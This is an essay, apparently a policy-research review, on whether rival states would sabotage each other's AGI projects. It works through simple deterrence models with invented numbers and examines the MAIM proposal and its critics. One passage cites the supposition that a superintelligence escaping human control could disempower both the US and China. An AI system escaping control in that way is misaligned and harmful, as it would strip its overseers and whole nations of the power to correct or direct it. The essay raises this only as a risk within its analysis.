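Two other contributors to the volume disagree about whether rapid AI progress makes an attack more likely. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that it leaves governments little time to think. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and ways of talking to each other, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

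The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period before AGI in which states can't judge each other's capabilities and assume the worst. She thinks faster development could be safer if governments could observe one another's progress. That would be hard to achieve, because a government that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its most important project. Brundage's concern seems more serious if the race is largely secret.

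### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. Veska, the runner-up, attacks Norland's project if

sL > rW + c

Here *s* is how much the attack cuts Norland's chance of gaining a decisive lead, and *L* is the loss Veska would suffer from that lead. The term *r* is the added risk of war, *W* is the harm a war would cause, and *c* covers the attack's other downsides, such as spending and lost access to Norland's networks.

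Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, cuts Norland's chance of a decisive lead from 60% to 40%. Then *s* is half of 20 percentage points, or 0.1. Let *W* be 200 and *c* be 1.

| Situation | Added risk of war (r) | Expected benefit (sL) | Expected cost (rW + c) | Veska's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland would gain an ordinary lead (L = 5) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 5 | Holds back |
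| Norland would gain a decisive lead (L = 100) | 0.02 | 10 | 5 | Attacks |
| Norland also sees the stakes as vital (L = 100) | 0.06 | 10 | 13 | Holds back |
| Veska thinks losing the race is as bad as war (L = 200) | 0.06 | 20 | 13 | Attacks |

With a 2% added risk of war, Veska attacks once *L* exceeds 50. Higher stakes can therefore end its restraint even if the cyber weapon has not improved. But high stakes also make Norland more likely to retaliate, which can restore Veska's restraint. If *L* is 100, Veska holds back once the added risk of war exceeds 4.5%.

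No intelligence service can reliably tell a 2% risk of war from a 6% one. If Veska thinks the risk is 2% when it is 6%, it will launch an attack it would reject if it knew the true risk. Kreps's worry about miscalculation applies here because the decision depends on a guess about how the victim will react.

Burdette and Demelash's four variables fit the model fairly well. The expected shift in power determines *L*, the effectiveness of an attack is *s*, and its costs are *rW* and *c*. A belief that war is inevitable reduces *r*, because an attack then adds little to the risk of war.

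Uncertainty about AGI doesn't necessarily produce restraint. If Veska thinks it has a 20% chance of losing 300 from Norland's lead and an 80% chance of losing nothing, its average loss is 60. That is enough to make Veska attack when the risk of war is 2%.

### How much would the loser lose?

Fearon argues in the RAND and Perry World House volume that a nuclear power would lose much less from a rival's AI lead than many people fear, because even a state with AGI couldn't safely invade a country that might still destroy some of its cities. He points out that North Korea's economy is minuscule next to those of the United States, China or South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States can't overthrow the North Korean government despite being richer and having a much stronger army, so an AGI-driven economic boom shouldn't let it overthrow China's.

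To escape this limit, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or build a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at about the same time. That would take thousands of steps that nobody could test together in advance. As an invented example, if a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the chance that they all work is about 37%. The rival could also add decoys, move its weapons at random and isolate its command systems more thoroughly.

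If Fearon is right, *L* may be too low to justify the risk of war, but he allows some exceptions. AGI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear rival values less than its own survival. A sudden one-sided advantage in penetrating military networks could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least for a while. His argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of enemy leaders and officers, though he considers that fanciful.

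A country can also suffer a lasting loss of power without being invaded. It might fall far behind economically, lose its allies or have to accept another country's rules for most new technology. Chinese leaders might consider that an enormous loss. Fearon's argument is strong against the fear of conquest but weaker against these other fears.

Leaders also might not find the argument from nuclear deterrence convincing. Delaney agrees that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralize every nuclear weapon, but still estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone got superintelligence. This is one analyst's estimate.

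### Deaths and lasting damage

Two of the conditions that may have kept earlier victims calm were that cyberattacks rarely killed anyone and did damage that victims could reverse.

An attack that only spoils a training run could meet the first condition, but an attack on a data center is less likely to, because hospitals, utilities or the armed forces may depend on the center. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim could see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended. This risk grows as a country relies more on AI.

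The absence of deaths might also do less to restrain the victim if a decisive AI lead were at stake. The public might not be angry about a failed training run, or even notice it, so leaders would be freer to respond mildly. But a president whose advisers said the country had just lost a permanent advantage would have reason to respond forcefully even without public anger.

Reversibility is a more serious problem, because the victim can't restore lost time. According to 华侨网's *鲁莽至极* (2026), a Chinese-language news article, the 2026 CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads China by several months in advanced AI. A two-week delay would leave most of such a lead intact, while a six-month delay could erase it.

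An attacker that wants to prevent a decisive AI lead can't easily choose a harmless delay, because the delay must be long enough to change who wins, and the victim can't accept a delay that long. Earlier cyberattacks on power grids or military databases posed less of this problem, since the attacker could send a message or gain a temporary advantage without causing the victim a permanent loss.

The damage from sabotaging an AI project is reversible if the victim's lead would not have been decisive, because the victim can still catch up. But if both sides believe the lead would have been decisive, they will treat the delay as permanent, even if engineers say the damage can be reversed.

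### Deniability and doubt about the attack

In a race between two countries, the victim of sabotage would have an obvious suspect, but there could be others. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete, and Mueller mentions that AI companies could attack their commercial rivals.

High stakes may lead a government to act on weaker evidence. Suppose retaliating against the right state would do 10 units of good and retaliating against the wrong one would do 30 units of harm. The government should be more than 75% sure before it acts. If higher stakes raise the benefit of correct retaliation to 30, that threshold falls to 50%. The threshold could instead rise if higher stakes also made punishing an innocent nuclear power much more harmful.

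Deniability helps keep the peace only if the loss is small enough for the victim to ignore. Ignoring an attack on a project that could secure a decisive AI lead would mean accepting a delay to that project.

Mueller points out that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may also have more limited effects. In the model, a covert attack might have a low *r* but also a low *s*. An operation large enough to cripple the whole American AI sector would be hard to hide, because the sector is large and many of its parts duplicate one another.

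**Doubt about whether the attack will work** restrains attackers less as the stakes rise. Mueller notes that unless attackers stand to lose a lot by trying, they have little reason not to try, however small the chance of success. An army loses soldiers and equipment in a failed invasion, but an attacker may lose very little in a failed cyberattack on an AI target.

Suppose Veska has a covert option that reduces Norland's chance of a decisive lead by only 2 percentage points, adds a 0.2% risk of war, and does other harm valued at 0.1. If *L* is 100, the expected benefit is 2 and the expected harm is 0.5, so Veska attacks even though the attack will probably achieve nothing. Doubt about success would deter Veska only if failure did serious harm, for example because Norland would discover the intrusion and close off a valuable source of intelligence.

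Doubt about their own military systems could also restrain both sides, according to Fearon. When each country suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will go as planned. He thinks this could mildly favor peace if the two sides were roughly equal. This doubt seems more likely to discourage a missile campaign than a small cyberattack, which the attacker could abandon if it failed.

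### Would attackers still hold back?

The country that is behind might refrain from sabotage because it has a better option. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy what it can and then put the technology to better use. Sabotage would undermine that plan by delaying the research China wanted to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use AGI that belonged to a private company.

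In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at close to the same time. They think uncertainty about the size and duration of a lead reduces the incentive for drastic action. As the model shows, whether it does depends on how leaders deal with uncertainty. Leaders who think a lead will probably be temporary may wait, but those who focus on the small chance of permanent domination may not.

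It may also be hard to choose when to attack. According to Delaney, the leader could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs so gradually that it never crosses a clear line. Even the point where AI begins to improve itself is unclear. The runner-up could keep postponing its attack until it was too late. But a cyberattack requires less agreement about where the line is than a missile strike does, so a nervous government might start with a cyberattack.

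In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) offers a more general reason for calm, expecting AGI to add to the existing security landscape and follow the path of earlier non-kinetic technologies. If so, states would probably spy on each other's AI projects and occasionally disrupt them, much as they do elsewhere in cyberspace. The comparison is a useful starting point, but it works best if AGI arrives gradually, and it is little help in predicting what a government would do if it believed it had three months left.

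The argument that restraint would fail seems stronger for covert cyberattacks. They are cheap, Delaney considers them already normal in international affairs, and the attacker can hope to deny them. The closest precedent is the International Crisis Wargame, in which most teams with the cyber exploit used it once the enemy had invaded. A government that expected to lose its independence to a rival's AI might feel as threatened as one that had been invaded.

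Most arguments for restraint are specifically arguments against war. Nuclear weapons make an invasion or missile campaign extremely dangerous, which could make a quiet cyberattack more attractive by comparison. Sabotage could therefore be frequent even if war is as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash report.

Fear of AI itself could push governments toward cooperation or toward attack. The last version of RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race adds cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and RAND finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. But Delaney notes that an American superintelligence that escaped human control could disempower China as well as the United States. If the Chinese government feared this and couldn't get an agreement, it would have another reason to attack.

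The leading country could reduce the temptation by making an attack less useful. RAND's proposed "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, whether or not the United States was winning. In the model, greater resilience lowers *s*. If spare capacity and good backups reduced *s* from 0.1 to 0.04, Veska's expected benefit from attacking a decisive lead would fall from 10 to 4, and it would hold back even at a 2% risk of war.

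### Would victims still hold back?

A victim of sabotage that still expects to win the AI race has a strong reason not to escalate. If an attack sets Norland back two months but leaves it four months ahead, going to war would risk its lead, its chip supply and perhaps its cities. It can instead repair the damage, strengthen its defenses and deal with the attacker later from a stronger position.

If the attack leaves Norland behind, however, Norland has to fear a decisive Veskan lead and so has a reason to attack preventively. Even mild sabotage could be dangerous in a close race, because a small delay might put Veska ahead.

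Retaliating in kind might not satisfy the victim. Mueller compares the problem to chess, where a losing player may gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If Norland and Veska each destroy half of the other's computing power, Norland loses more because it had the better project. To do equal damage, Norland would have to hit something outside Veska's AI sector, such as its economy or armed forces. This makes the mild, matching response of some earlier games less attractive.

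Fearon describes conflicts between nuclear powers as auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it has the weaker army. In a dispute over something minor, one side will probably drop out early. When both sides think an AI race will determine their future, they may both be unwilling to stop raising the risk.

But neither side wants to win if that means a nuclear war, and leaders usually know this. Mueller notes that major wars have been rare over the past 80 years despite plenty of hostility between states, and that leaders tend not to knowingly take large risks when they go to war. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. That is a large exception, because leaders would believe this in a crisis over a decisive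 AI lead.

Delaney estimates about a 60% chance that the United States would back down and slow its AI development rather than risk a world war. It would be more willing if China offered to slow down too. It might refuse because giving in would look weak, because it thought China was bluffing, or because it could continue the work at protected or scattered sites.

Delaney multiplies this estimate by the 70% chance that China would expect disempowerment and a 60% chance that it would then attack and cause a delay of at least six months, which gives about 25%. The calculation treats the steps as largely independent, but Delaney acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong American response. The figures are best read as a rough summary of one person's reasoning.

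If a decisive AI lead were at stake, victims of sabotage seem more likely to limit their response than rivals are to refrain from sabotage, provided the attack is limited and leaves the victim ahead. The stakes alone might suggest the opposite, but waiting is an option for a victim that expects to win and not for a runner-up.

### What if sabotage fails?

If the first attempt fails, the rival's project continues and the rival is more alert. The attacker could then give up, try again, negotiate, turn to espionage or use force. The table extends the model to these options with more invented numbers, still counting war as a loss of 200.

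| Option | Cut in the rival's chance of a decisive lead (s) | Added risk of war (r) | Other costs (c) | Benefit if L = 100 | Benefit if L = 200 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cyberattack | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Second cyberattack, after discovery | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Missile strike on data centers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8 | 40 | 80 | 68 |

If *L* is 100, the attacker tries one cyberattack and then stops, because neither a second cyberattack nor a missile strike is worthwhile. If *L* is 200, a second cyberattack still isn't worthwhile, but a missile strike is. Failed sabotage could therefore lead to either restraint or open force, depending on how badly the attacker fears losing. With different numbers, repeated cyberattacks could be the best choice, for example if the victim never discovered the first one.

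A cyberattack meant as a substitute for war could still lead to one. If the victim also suspects that missiles will follow a failed cyberattack, it may prepare its forces, and the attacker may take those preparations as a sign that war is near.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, list covert cyberattacks and possible physical strikes on data centers as ways to sabotage a project. Delaney ranks the options from most to least likely: cyberattacks, deniable physical sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons.

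Moving up that ladder slowly could give the two governments time to negotiate and show that the attacker is serious. Showing seriousness matters for China because many of its past "final warnings" were followed by little action. But a slow climb also gives the victim time to finish its model or move the work somewhere safer, so an attacker with only a few months left may decide to skip the intermediate rungs.

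American analysts already discuss more escalatory options in public. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first, including preventive cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centers. He calls military action the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*. William Hartung, an arms analyst, said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future, 华侨网 reported.

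Even a failed attack may delay the victim a little if it prompts a move to hardened facilities, which Delaney points out would take time and money. China could also claim to have planted malicious code in an American model, whether or not it had done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes. Making the claim would take little effort, but China would give up deniability, and the United States might respond as if the claim were true.

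Mueller advises governments against secret preventive attacks on a serious adversary unless they are confident the attack is worthwhile and are prepared for exposure and escalation. A government that ordered sabotage to avoid choosing between war and defeat would probably not be prepared for either. If the attack failed, the government would still have to choose between war and defeat, with less time and an angrier rival.

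## Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if one state makes a bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, so a state that expects this has less reason to try.

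Rivals have a motive to attack a superintelligence project whether they expect its owner to control the superintelligence or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to damage. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that the threat of intervention could be enough to deter rivals without anyone having to attack.

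The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, however, states would sabotage a project rather than retaliate for an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That isn't an encouraging precedent for deterrence, because Iran kept enriching uranium despite years of sabotage and was then bombed.

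### The ladder

MAIM's threats increase in severity:

1. Spies find out how far the rival has got.
2. Covert sabotage spoils training runs, and the attacker can deny it.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the project and show that the attacker is serious.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centers or the infrastructure they depend on.
5. Hostilities spread to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, and several of their proposals are meant to keep any conflict limited. Governments would discuss the escalation ladder with each other beforehand. They would build data centers in remote areas so that an attack would kill few people. They would also find ways to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs consumer services, first through espionage and later through inspections.

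Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. In practice, Delaney writes, someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence might oppose giving AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival has less need for missiles if its cyberattacks work.

The threat probably does not deter anyone yet. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, but they write that most frontier AI companies are planning for one. The companies may still be too far from it for rivals to have made threats, in which case any deterrence would come later.

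*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI studies the dangers of superintelligence and agrees that states won't sit idly by while a rival builds it. Most of the conditions concern whether rivals can see a dangerous project in time, whether they know what would trigger an attack, whether they could do enough damage, and whether anyone would believe the threat.

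### Seeing the project in time

A government can count a rival's chips and photograph its data centers, but these are imperfect signs of progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and these don't show up in satellite photos. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure than American developers, and senior US officials said the release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised them.

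Two kinds of mistake could follow. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, concludes that China is racing ahead, and sabotages a harmless project. In a false negative, American spies miss an important new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Because the second mistake looks much worse, a frightened government may accept a high risk of the first. Its rival may foresee this and attack before it is sabotaged by mistake.

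More spying would help, but it is risky. A spy who can see a rival's progress can also steal its research, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. Both sides might also spread false information to make their projects look less advanced. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, so there are many places to watch. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate.

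Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, but a government that had publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects would feel pressure to act on a misreading of its rival, whereas without MAIM it might do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect states to have enough time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but they say most projections put it at months to years. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a recursion, two to be sure of it and one to attack. A nine-month recursion would leave the rival three months to spare, but a two-month one would produce superintelligence before the rival noticed anything. Even in the slower case, the rival would have to have prepared its attack already, and past cyber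 operations suggest that preparation could take years.

Inspections could shorten the first two steps, but MIRI thinks MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular. Under MAIM, a state would threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections. But the threat applies when the rival crosses a line, and without inspections the state may not know if that has happened. MIRI thinks the state might have to threaten other targets to get inspections, which would look much more like blackmail.

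The rival may also have legitimate reasons to refuse. In the RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that a group of leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. That would make inspections less intrusive, but it wouldn't reveal a civilian laboratory close to superintelligence.

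### Agreeing on a line

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the line that triggers retaliation is clear because nobody could mistake a large nuclear attack for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI has no equivalent line, because a state could advance by "salami slicing", taking steps that each seem too small to be worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation without human help. They think disruption is clearly justified at that point. But MIRI considers this very late to react, and companies will probably approach it gradually, as AI does a larger share of their research each year. An earlier line would be safer but would also prohibit ordinary work, because a model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research.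 Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training, so a model that was below the line in March could be above it in June.

MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other governments can monitor those more easily than research. But such a line would hold back much of the useful AI development that MAIM is supposed to permit.

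Vague red lines can also deter, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test it. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which is restrained by not knowing exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft.

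These are good examples, but they concern things a state could do to someone else. A government deciding whether to fly over another country's territory knows the flight would be provocative. An AI company may see nothing provocative about improving its own model, so its government has less reason to wonder how far it can go before a rival responds.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that, as a last resort, a state can sabotage a rival's project early to show the rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the rival realizes that sabotage occurred, so a victim that blames a software fault gets no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't require attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state no matter who is behind it. But a victim that detects sabotage and suspects the wrong country will draw the wrong lesson. An open cyberattack is a clearer warning, but the attacker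 gives up deniability.

### Doing enough damage

The threat of sabotage can deter a state from continuing an AI project only if the state would rather stop than risk an attack. In an earlier RAND critique, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that stopping is about as bad for the state as being sabotaged, because it loses its program either way. So it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

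MIRI draws on the distinction between deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which makes the state suffer even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging a training run is a form of denial, but it would probably only delay the project, since developers can restart from a checkpoint. In an illustration with invented numbers, a decisive lead is worth 100 to the developer's government, the project costs 10, and stopping scores zero, assuming the rival would stop too.

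| What the government expects | Chance of success | Average gain | Total costs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 50% | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Sabotage that probably only delays the project | 40% | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Sabotage that almost certainly stops it | 5% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| A probable delay, plus attacks on other targets that cost 35 | 40% | 40 | 45 | −5 |

The threat of a delay barely affects the government's decision. The government stops only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed or if the rival also threatens other punishments, which moves the conflict toward the top of the ladder. MIRI adds that governments often avoid risks even when taking them would be better on average. A cautious government might therefore stop at a much lower chance of failure than this table implies, while one that feared domination by its rival might not stop at all.

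Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could currently do a lot of damage. Frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival's project. The rival would have to spend resources on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored all warnings and protected its project anyway, other states would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps".

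The first two benefits are plausible. The third is less convincing, because a developer also has to protect its models from criminals and ordinary spies. A rival that took good security as proof of hostile intentions could attack a company that was only trying to prevent the theft of its model weights.

### Making the threat believable

A state that threatens sabotage has to accept the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this could ignore a Chinese threat of sabotage.

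Hendrycks and Khoja use this same American policy to show that vague threats can work. It supports their point, but it also suggests that the United States could deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Whether the threat of retaliation would prevail over the threat of sabotage may depend on whether the United States treated an AI data center as critical infrastructure, and a state planning an attack couldn't be sure.

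Threats of physical attack would be even less credible. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it, so the threat might encourage the leading state to hurry. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds of targets if a few data centers did most of the training, but the leading state could respond to the threat by spreading training across more of them.

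According to Hendrycks and Khoja, intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rival AI projects or prepare to disrupt them, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. They also expect attitudes to sabotage to change as governments understand superintelligence better, and note that MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930. These arguments make threats of cyberattack fairly believable. They give less support to threats of missile strikes, which political leaders would have to approve and which Wildeford and Delaney describe as beyond the pale under current norms.

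### Protecting projects instead

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", reverses much of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their AI industries and societies harder to damage by dispersing and concealing facilities, building in spare capacity, and preparing essential services to operate during disruptions.

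He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, in which peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. Under MAIM, both sides stay constantly ready to strike first. He also expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one state complete dominance. If so, there would be no clear line to enforce and less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree because they think a recursion could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

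Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose something similar for the United States alone. They draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The "Rideout" strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterward. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

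A country can start to protect itself without its rival's agreement, which is a considerable advantage over MAIM. But in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller acknowledges that the country has to pay for most of the protection in advance, and that an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. Stronger security also slows research, which a government will find hardest to accept if it believes the first country to reach AGI will win.

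*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a more serious objection. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM-style deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. A runner-up that feared domination would lose its mildest way of slowing the leader. Mazarr's plan partly answers this by also protecting AI facilities from physical attack, but dispersing and hardening them would take time, and a nervous rival might strike before the work was finished. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM even suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage a project for trying to build a large underground data center.

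MAIM therefore treats cyber sabotage as a way to avoid war, while Mazarr and the Rideout strategy treat it as a danger to eliminate. MAIM's case for leaving projects vulnerable depends on victims tolerating sabotage, and earlier wargames support this assumption only for limited attacks. Mazarr and the Rideout strategy require less tolerance from victims, but they need the runner-up to accept that it can't stop the leader.

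### Has any game tested the threat?

No published exercise seems to have tested whether the threat of sabotage alone slows an AI project. The closest evidence is a MIRI essay on its author's experience of two tabletop exercises, "Superintelligence Rising" (apparently Intelligence Rising) and the AI 2027 exercise. In these exercises, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both projects continued, but more slowly, and the author had never seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development.

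This is one person's impression of what the essay calls a limited sample, but it bears directly on MAIM. The players knew that their rivals could sabotage them and raced anyway, so the threat alone didn't deter them. The essay calls the result a stable dynamic, which suggests that the sabotage stayed fairly limited. Hendrycks and Khoja could cite this as evidence that the lower rungs of the escalation ladder work as intended. But it doesn't establish their main claim that states would not continue a bid for dominance if they expected a robust response.

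Other exercises offer only partial evidence. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, fear of American cyberattacks slows China's project, but only after actual attacks. Some games of Intelligence Rising ended in last-minute talks, but the facilitators don't say that fear of sabotage led to them. RAND's Day After exercises had no Chinese team to make a threat or respond to one.

Sandia's Tantalus game comes closest in design, since threats in it could stop a planned cyberattack. Under MAIM, a threat must persuade a player to give up its own most valuable project, which is harder. Someone could adapt the game by giving players such a project and letting rivals threaten to sabotage it.

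The test would need a comparison group, because facilitators can't record a project that a team decides not to start. For example, if the leading team pursues superintelligence in 90 of 100 games without any means of sabotage, but in only 60 of 100 games where the runner-up can sabotage it, the threat has probably prevented about a third of the attempts. If the second figure is 88, the threat has prevented almost none, even if the sabotage that follows is mild. The organizers would also have to check whether teams that appeared to stop had really stopped or had just moved the project where their rivals couldn't see it.
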